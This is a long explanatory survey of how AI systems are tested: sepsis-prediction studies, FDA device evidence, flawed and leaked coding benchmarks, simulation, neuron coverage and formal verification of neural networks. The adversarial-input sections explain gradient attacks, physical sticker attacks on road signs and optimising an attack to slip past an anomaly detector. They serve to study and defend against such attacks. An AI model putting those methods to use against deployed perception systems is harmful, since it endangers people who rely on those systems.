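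Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. The analysis had measured how well the tool predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised, with onset dated to when they recognised it.

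University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) describes a later study that tested the tool's scores for 77,000 adults, using less and less of each patient's record. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the tool ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87 per cent of the time. That fell to 62 per cent with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspect that the tool was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

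The tool also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A test at a new hospital would reveal this kind of shift. Ordinary held-out tests at Epic would not have revealed the shortcut, however many were run, because the held-out records would have contained the same antibiotic orders and billing codes.

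### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Three groups published tests of it in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems just after each had switched it on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians, at Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also tested it silently, at three hospitals around Boston and without local adjustment.

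| Test | Version | Hospital visits | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, adjusted locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, as supplied | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

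The new version is clearly better. In the 2026 study of four health systems, the original reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicion. It still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at the order for cultures or antibiotics, but a fall to 0.75 when they used the lactate test as the cutoff. Most alarms are still false, as one would expect when only 2 to 7 per cent of patients have the condition.

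Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count, and at Michigan these were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the tool caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases, not 60. Testing the tool in live use can also affect the results, because an alarm may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the standard definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch.

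The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided that problem and is a nearly ideal example of the standard procedure. The team trained the tool on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, froze it, and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. But the result still depended on which official definition of sepsis served as the oracle. The same scores gave an area under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three different definitions.

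The average also hid weaker performance in some groups. For patients admitted to hospital, the area under the curve was 0.75, against 0.89 overall. Two-thirds of the emergency department visits were by people who were sent home. Few of them had sepsis, and it is easy to rank a person with a sprained ankle below one with a failing kidney. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the figure for patients over 69 was also 0.75, against 0.86 overall, and that group had more than half of the sepsis cases.

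Tuttle and colleagues have a more basic objection to the usual way of scoring such tools, which counts only each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, they had taken the highest score in the eight hours before onset, but a nurse who gets alarms all day doesn't know when sepsis will begin. When they instead scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 from a similar analysis, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Local training may explain some of the difference, and the two groups also averaged over time differently.

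None of these studies could show whether the tool saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

### Evidence behind authorised medical devices

Independent researchers tested Epic's tool more often than most medical AI because it was so widely used. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the devices, or 2.5 per cent, to a registered clinical trial. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial that measured patient outcomes such as death or serious illness.

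In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted clinical performance studies rather than trials, and found a much higher share. Of 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 505 (56 per cent) had a reported clinical performance study, 218 had none, and the public documents for the other 180 did not contain the information. A performance study may show only that a device reads images accurately. Most devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one, which does not require a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers in FDA documents, so they will have missed any that the documents didn't mention. The true share of devices with a trial is probably above their figure of 2.5 per cent, but it would have to be many times higher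 for such trials to be normal.

It is unclear whether the missing evidence matters. Manufacturers recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one, but these figures rest on only 43 recalls, and devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study. The interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a fault can lead to a recall only if someone notices it.

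### Performance after installation

A system that passed its test can later perform worse, even if no one changes it, because the cases it is given come to differ from those in the test. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patients, imaging equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of this drift.

It is hard to say how often this happens in medicine. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who studied 128 combinations of a model and a dataset from several fields and found that performance declined in 91 per cent of them. The review cautions that this figure is not an estimate for pathology tools, and describes drift as a risk that may or may not materialise. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues checked for drift week by week and found none, but they watched for less than six months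 and would have missed any later drop, such as one caused by a new scanner.

Few hospitals seem well placed to notice when an AI system performs poorly. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring of radiology AI often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few published accounts of practical experience to guide them in monitoring these algorithms.

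Monitoring also requires correct answers to compare the system's output with, and automation can remove the people who supply them. If software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, no radiologist reads those images, and the usual audits of disagreements between readers stop. One remedy is to have radiologists read a random sample of the images the software classified as normal. The sample has to be large, because even if they check 300 images and find no missed disease, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

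### When the test is wrong

In all these cases, the testers assumed the answer key was roughly right, even when they argued over definitions. OpenAI found much larger faults in two programming tests that AI companies had used to rank their models.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in 12 public software projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and gets the point if the fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having three experts review each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a further review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they judged 59.4 per cent of the 138 to be materially flawed. Some hidden tests required a particular function name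 that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix under another name failed. Others checked for extra features that the problem did not call for.

The 59 per cent figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty problems are bound to be common among those. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum, since the engineers did not audit the other 362. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for a better model to score higher.

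Leakage raised scores, because the bug reports and their fixes are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Google's did so when given only a problem's reference number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Faulty tests lower scores and leakage raises them, by amounts that differ between models, so nobody can simply correct the old results.

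OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would also switch to the new test for a clearer signal. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated those, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each problem, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

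This estimate describes the whole test better than the earlier one because the filter covered every problem, though any faults the filter missed would raise it. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 problems, but the agents counted only 531 sound problems. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have come from broken problems, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and in other cases a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months is too large for faulty problems alone to explain, but a gap of a few points between two companies' models could easily be noise.

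OpenAI was auditing tests that its own models compete on. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a leaked test can make rivals look better, especially those with openly available models. The first audit also started from problems that an OpenAI model had failed, so it would find tests that reject good answers but miss tests that accept bad ones. However, OpenAI published evidence that its own model had seen the answers, and it later retracted its own advice. It also printed several of the faulty problems, which are public, so any programmer can check whether the function name was missing from the description.

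## Searching for failures with altered inputs and simulation

Even a sound test on held-out data will usually miss rare failures, which are also scarce in training data. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* that data sets contain too few rare failures and unsafe scenarios, which makes models less reliable in critical cases.

Testers look for failures deliberately by altering inputs until the system gets one wrong, or by building difficult situations in a simulator. These methods can find failures in hours that random testing would take years to find. But they don't show how often those failures will happen in use, because the testers chose the cases to be hard.

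### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a system give a wrong answer. The school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich is an example. Finding such an input is an optimisation problem, much like training. During training, software calculates a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts the network's settings to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the settings fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. If f is the network, x the picture, y the correct label and L the loss, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε.

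Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe two standard ways to do this. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, then shifts all the pixels at once by ε in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent starts with a small random change, then repeats this gradient step many times within the permitted range until the label changes or time runs out.

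Tiny changes can fool an image detector because pictures have so many pixels. Suppose a detector adds up 40,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a person if the total is above zero. An attacker who moves every pixel by one shade of grey out of 256, choosing each direction to lower the total, reduces it by 40,000 × 0.01 = 400. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out and the total typically changes by only 0.01 × √40,000 = 2. An attacker can therefore easily flip the result for a picture with a total of 100, though random noise of the same size is very unlikely to. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be only 10 for a picture with 100 pixels. Real networks are not simple sums, but many behave roughly like one for small enough changes.

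An attacker who cannot set the pixels in a robot's camera can still put a sticker on a sign. The design must fit the area the sticker covers and use colours that a printer can produce. It must also raise the average loss over many distances, angles and kinds of light, because the camera will record the sticker under all of them. These limits make the problem harder, and the sticker is usually visible, though it may pass for graffiti. Ranjbar and colleagues give doctored road signs as an example of an attack that could lead a vehicle to make a dangerous decision.

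An attacker's success rate doesn't measure how often a system will fail in ordinary use. An attack that changes a detector's output on 90 per cent of pictures does not mean that the robot will miss 90 per cent of pedestrians, because drizzle, unlike an attack, isn't designed to cause errors. Conversely, a network that withstands every small alteration may still fail in fog, since the National Academies note that simple changes to pixels often cannot describe real shifts such as a change in the weather. Adversarial inputs do show that the smoothness assumption can fail even between two pictures that look identical to a person.

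### Defences

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial inputs, label them correctly and train the network on them. It mostly protects against the attacks the engineers used. Yang and colleagues compared gradient-based attacks with a tool that applies changes such as rotation and blurring. Retraining on the failures found by one method did not fix those found by the other, even when the tool could only change pixel values, as the gradient-based attacks do.

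Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on error-triggering inputs can make it more fragile, because it may learn conflicting properties from different inputs. In 2026, Ranjbar and colleagues still treated manipulated perception as a threat and recommended anomaly detectors that monitor the sensors and the object detector. Some of these detectors reconstruct the input and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. Others compare the input with a prediction or flag the network's low-confidence outputs.

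Such detectors need a very low false alarm rate. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1 per cent would give six false alarms a minute, which is too many for a robot that stops at each one. An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the optimisation and search for a change that makes the model fail without setting off the detector.

A failed attack may also be weak evidence that a network is robust. Some defences only make the gradient uninformative, so the attacker's software can't use it to find a harmful change to the pixels, even though one still exists. A tester has to try attacks that don't use the gradient, and attacks designed for the specific defence, before concluding that the network is more robust.

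### Counting active neurons

Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. This is the share of a network's neurons, its small computing units, that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute.

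Neuron coverage varies from one test set to another. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 per cent, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete. The results probably differ so much because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated.

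There is also reason to doubt the analogy between neurons and lines of code, because activating a neuron once reveals less than running a line once. A line with a typing error will often fail whenever it runs. A neuron has no such fault of its own, because the network's mistakes come from how thousands of outputs combine. The same neuron may be active both when the network finds a pedestrian and when it misses one.

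Testers can use neuron coverage to guide the search for failures. They alter a picture, keep the new version if it activates neurons that no earlier test activated, and then alter that version again. If the analogy with code coverage holds, this should find more faults than a search that ignores coverage, and test sets with high coverage should reveal more faults than those with low coverage.

Coverage measures mostly don't track a model's errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* brings together 19 empirical studies published by May 2025. In 2019, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and mistakes on natural pictures. They concluded that earlier high-coverage tests had found many errors mainly because the tests were generated with adversarial methods. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size that contained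 different shares of adversarial inputs. Neuron coverage did not rise with the number of errors, but it rose with the number of different classes of object in the pictures. Surprise coverage, which compares the neurons' outputs on a test with their outputs on the training data, did track errors. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found some correlations, but they varied with the size of the test set and the kind of alteration.

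Yang and colleagues similarly found, using four data sets and nine models, that gradient methods uncovered more defects than the coverage-driven tool. They also retrained models on generated pictures that had raised coverage and, separately, on ones that hadn't, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title.

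*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar mistakes so that 50 versions of one error would not count as 50 faults. The study then drew 60 sets of pictures at each of five set sizes. For one network that classifies small photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of distinct faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.22, and none of the five values was statistically significant. A measure of how varied the pictures were, which needs no access to the network's neurons, had higher but still weak correlations of 0.25 to 0.32.

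Some researchers have had more success with other ways of measuring coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" fail more often, in every model tried. The method identifies these pathways by linking neurons to test outcomes, so this result is not very surprising. The method may help an engineer locate a weakness, but it is less useful for deciding whether a new network has been tested enough.

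*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure called NLC, based on how widely the outputs of a whole layer of neurons vary together, and claimed that it reflects a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute that it measures coverage at all. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

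Kim and colleagues don't reject coverage altogether. They fairly object to much of the negative evidence because researchers have mostly tested coverage measures against adversarial inputs, while developers also count mistakes in model code or badly chosen training settings as faults. No comprehensive collection of such real faults exists, so it is still partly open whether higher coverage finds more of them. But nobody has shown that a particular percentage is enough, so a council would learn almost nothing about a robot's safety from its maker's report of 95 per cent neuron coverage.

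### Running a scenario in simulation

Altered pictures test the detector on one frame at a time. To find out whether the robot hits anybody, testers need a sequence of events in which the robot's actions affect what it sees next, and they usually begin in simulation. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes the approach as testing vehicles in representative and dangerous situations rather than relying only on total mileage.

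To simulate the toddler who steps out from behind an advertising board, a tester first builds a scene with a pavement, the board, a child who can walk and a model of the robot's motors and brakes. She then decides what can vary, such as the robot's speed, the child's speed, the moment the child steps out, the distance from the board to the robot's path, the light and the grip of the pavement. Ten values for each of these six variables would make a million combinations.

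In each run, the simulator works out what the camera would record and passes it to the robot's real software. The software outputs a motor command, and the simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and repeats the cycle. The run's score should be more detailed than "hit" or "missed". Useful measures include the smallest gap between the robot and the child, and the time to collision, which is how long they would take to meet if neither changed speed. If one run leaves a gap of 60 centimetres and another leaves 40, an optimiser can explore cases like the second one. If both were scored only as "missed", it would have no basis for choosing between them.

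The optimiser will also exploit any unrealistic conditions the tester forgot to rule out. It may report a collision with a toddler who runs at 20 miles an hour or appears half inside the board. Image generators have a similar weakness. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Riccio and colleagues found in 2023 that generated images were often valid but no longer matched their original labels. Someone has to check that a failure is possible before engineers spend time on it, and then repeat some of the runs on a test track, with a soft dummy in place of the child.

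### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A search that produces 50 collisions identifies 50 things to fix, but a council also needs to know how often such collisions would happen. Plain sampling estimates this by drawing scenarios as often as they occur in real life and counting the failures. If p is the probability of failure and n is the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). If the failure probability is one in a million, reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail.

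Importance sampling produces those 100 failures in fewer tests. The tester runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in life, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If scenario x has probability P(x) in life and Q(x) in the test, a failure in it counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose the altered sampler makes the robot fail in 1 per cent of runs, and every scenario that ends in failure is 10,000 times as common in the test as in reality. Each failure then has a weight of one ten-thousandth, so the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 0.0001, which is again one in a million. The relative standard error now depends on the 1 per cent failure rate in the test, so about 10,000 runs, with about 100 failures, are enough for a 10 per cent error. This is one ten-thousandth of the runs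 needed without the altered sampler.

This depends on the tester knowing where the danger is. Suppose half of the real failures come from children behind boards and half from glare off wet paving, and the tester has thought only of the children. Her sampler makes the robot fail because of a child in 1 per cent of runs, but makes glare failures rarer than in reality, at one in 100 million runs. In 10,000 runs she will almost certainly see no glare failure. She will report a failure probability of about one in 2 million, half the true figure, with a standard error of about 10 per cent. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because about once in 10,000 such experiments a glare failure will appear, with a weight of 50, and push the estimate up to about 1 in 200. These rare high estimates make the average over all the experiments correct, but nearly every tester will get an estimate that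 is too low and see no sign of the error in her results.

### Faster tests for self-driving cars

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash. In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive as human drivers do in recorded data, except when a neural network makes one of them perform a hostile manoeuvre. The network learns when to do this and which manoeuvre to choose. The researchers weighted each crash by how likely its events would have been in ordinary traffic.

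Training that network was the hard part, because almost nothing happens in most traffic. The researchers removed the moments that could not soon lead to a crash and trained only on the rest. One example of what they kept, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, is another driver running a red light. In a preliminary task, where the aim was only to make the tested car crash, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7 per cent learned to cause crashes.

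The main experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The researchers wanted a confidence interval that extended no more than 30 per cent of the estimate on either side. This took 190 million drives with ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated roundabout modelled on one in Germany, the trained traffic reduced the number from 8.9 million to 3,760. The paper reports speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across its experiments.

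The car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives in the trained traffic, against 1.58 in every 10 million in ordinary traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 drives would have been enough for the stated precision. The test needed 91,000, about ten times as many, probably because the weights varied so much. The comparison also leaves out the simulation needed to train the traffic. That omission matters less if developers can reuse the trained traffic. The researchers did reuse it for a second driving model without retraining, and the speed-up was about 1,000 times.

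To check the weighted results, the researchers compared them with 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. At the crash rate they report, those drives would contain only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark has a relative standard error of about 16 per cent. The agreement therefore rules out a large error but not a modest one, and it is weaker evidence for each separate type of crash. The researchers also found that the method underestimated the crash rate when the network controlling the traffic learned from data it had generated itself. They discovered this by comparing the results with the ordinary simulation, which a developer can't do if they chose the method because ordinary simulation needs too much computation.

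They also drove a real Lincoln car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which was synchronized with the real car's movements. This tests real brakes and steering without risking anyone's life. But a camera cannot see a simulated car, so the software must receive information about it in some other way, and the test presumably provides little evidence about whether the car would have detected a real one.

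Later work has tried to make the search more efficient. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test environment to the vehicle under test, which makes sense because two vehicles may have different weaknesses. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* uses a risk field to give the learning software guidance about danger at every moment, not only when a crash happens. Both approaches reduce the simulated driving needed, but neither shows how well the simulation matches real driving.

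### What a simulator leaves out

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with the team's own simulation of ordinary traffic. They argue that this simulation can represent real-world safety because they built it from recordings of real driving. But those recordings don't necessarily show how people would behave around a driverless car. Some drivers may pull out in front of one because they expect it to brake. Simulations for pavement robots have the same problem, since most recorded pedestrians have never met one. Children may jump in front of a robot to see whether it stops.

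Simulators also have trouble reproducing what real sensors record. A real camera collects dirt and raindrops, and a glass bus shelter reflects and transmits light in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate. Better graphics are not enough, because adversarial inputs show that a picture that looks realistic to a person may still mislead a network. Engineers can compare the detector's output on a photograph with its output on a simulated picture of the same scene. If it finds the wheelchair in one and misses it in the other, the simulated picture is not good enough for that test.

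A simulator contains only what people put into it. An optimiser can combine rain, a toddler and a low sun in ways no engineer would have thought of, but it cannot test the robot against a guide rope hung across the pavement if the simulator has no ropes. Varying the existing parts more widely does not help. New parts have to come from reports of real incidents, from people who know the street, or from running the robot there under supervision.

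### Checking the simulator

A simulator also needs to be validated for a stated use. Engineers usually check its parts separately, for example by measuring the robot's stopping distance on dry and wet paving and comparing it with the simulated distance. They then replay recorded journeys in the simulator to see whether the robot makes the same decisions, and rerun a sample of simulated scenarios on a track. If they adjust the simulated grip until the results match, they need new track runs for the final comparison, just as a network needs to be tested on held-out data.

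A simulator can match the real failure rate without identifying which scenarios cause the failures. Suppose the robot fails 10 of 200 scenarios in the simulator and 10 of the same 200 on the track, but only three of the failures are the same. The failure rates match, yet the simulator missed seven of the ten real failures. A team that used it to look for weaknesses would spend most of its time fixing failures that didn't occur on the track.

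A simulator's predictions about rare events are the hardest to check. If it predicts one collision in a million runs, nobody can do enough track runs to confirm that rate. Engineers can compare near misses in simulation and on the track, since these are far more common, and assume that a simulator that gets them right is also right about collisions. This assumption is reasonable when a collision is just a slightly worse near miss, as with late braking, but much less so when the cause is different, as when the detector misses the person and the robot does not brake.

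### When a search finds nothing

A failure found in simulation is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can try to reproduce it on a track. If a search finds no failure, they have nothing to reproduce, so the value of the result depends on the quality of the search and the simulator. The result is weak evidence of safety if the search was short, if it began from a few similar scenes, or if the oracle didn't count near misses as failures. It is weaker still if the developers have repeatedly used the same search to improve the robot, because they will have fixed the failures it can find and perhaps left others.

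Testers can measure a search's strength by planting faults and seeing how many it detects. Kim and colleagues created 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image network. The ordinary test pictures exposed 44 of them, and adversarially altered versions of the same pictures exposed 46, even though the alterations had not changed any of the original network's answers. Some of the undetected faults may have been harmless. But if the makers of a delivery robot ran a search that missed half the faults they had planted, they should not be very reassured when it found no others.

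## Proving that a failure cannot occur

When a search finds no failure, testers still don't know whether one exists. For some properties of some networks, engineers can find out by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

A single proof can rule out a failure for every input in a set. No finite number of tests can do this for an infinite set, and even the slight variations of one picture are too many to test. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels can go up by one shade, go down by one or stay the same, there are 3^3,072 versions.

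### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose an engineer wants software to prove that a small network's output, y, never exceeds 0.5. The network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that each output max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output y is the first unit's value minus the second's. These values are always equal, so y is always 0.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of possible values at each step. Because x lies between 0 and 1, so does the output of each unit. The largest difference these ranges allow is 1 − 0 and the smallest is 0 − 1, so y must lie between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The calculation treats the units separately, so it includes cases where one outputs 1 while the other outputs 0, which cannot happen.

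The software can tighten the bounds by splitting the input range in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0.5 and 1, and y again lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the property holds.

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The software bounds the output on each piece, sets aside the pieces where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest. It also tries individual inputs, and if one breaks the property, it reports that input as a counterexample. If time runs out before the software proves the property on every piece or finds a counterexample, the engineer still doesn't know whether the property holds.

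The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. To prove that y never exceeds 0.1, the software has to split the input into ten pieces. A network with five inputs, each split into ten pieces, would have 100,000 combinations to check, and a picture has thousands of inputs.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. The leading tools bound each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers, so the bounds still depend on x. Suppose x can run from −1 to 1. Each unit's output then lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5. This proves the original property over a wider range without any split. Splitting the range once at zero, where the units switch on, then shows that y is exactly 0 on both sides.

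### Why the cost grows so fast

Once it is known which units are on and which are off, a network of this type is a linear formula, and its output is easy to bound. But n undecided units have up to 2^n on-off combinations, so each extra unit can double the work. For 300 undecided units, the worst case is about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

The problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known method that always finds one or rules one out takes explosively longer in the worst case as the network grows. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem can be this hard even for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for networks only four units wide. The problem may be even harder for the rounded arithmetic that real devices use, according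 to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

These results concern the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Some developers therefore use faster methods that are not guaranteed to reach an answer. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes such methods, which calculate a region certain to contain every output. The proof is complete if the whole region satisfies the property, but the network may still satisfy it even if part of the region does not.

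### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, which had 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The time limit averaged a little over two minutes per case. These are some of its results:

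| Task and permitted changes | Numerical settings in network | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice, over ranges of flight conditions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification, over rewordings | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition, over tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | About 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
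| Photographs in 100 classes, over small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Road signs, over pixel changes of 1 to 15 shades | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, over changes to some or all pixels | 138 million | About 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 per cent is not the share of practical problems the tool could solve. Nearly a third of the cases came from the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91 per cent. The competitors also voted on which problems to include in the main track. However, the people who supplied some of the picture problems had removed the easiest cases.

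A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but none of the 45 for road signs, where it mostly found counterexamples. When the allowed change to the input is small enough, most units stay fixed on or off, so the tool has few separate cases to check. Larger changes leave more units undecided and are more likely to cause a real failure.

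Tools for checking the aircraft networks have become much faster. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and others never finished. Now three tools settle all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. Branching contributes a lot to these results. A deliberately simple entry that used straight-line bounds without branching proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

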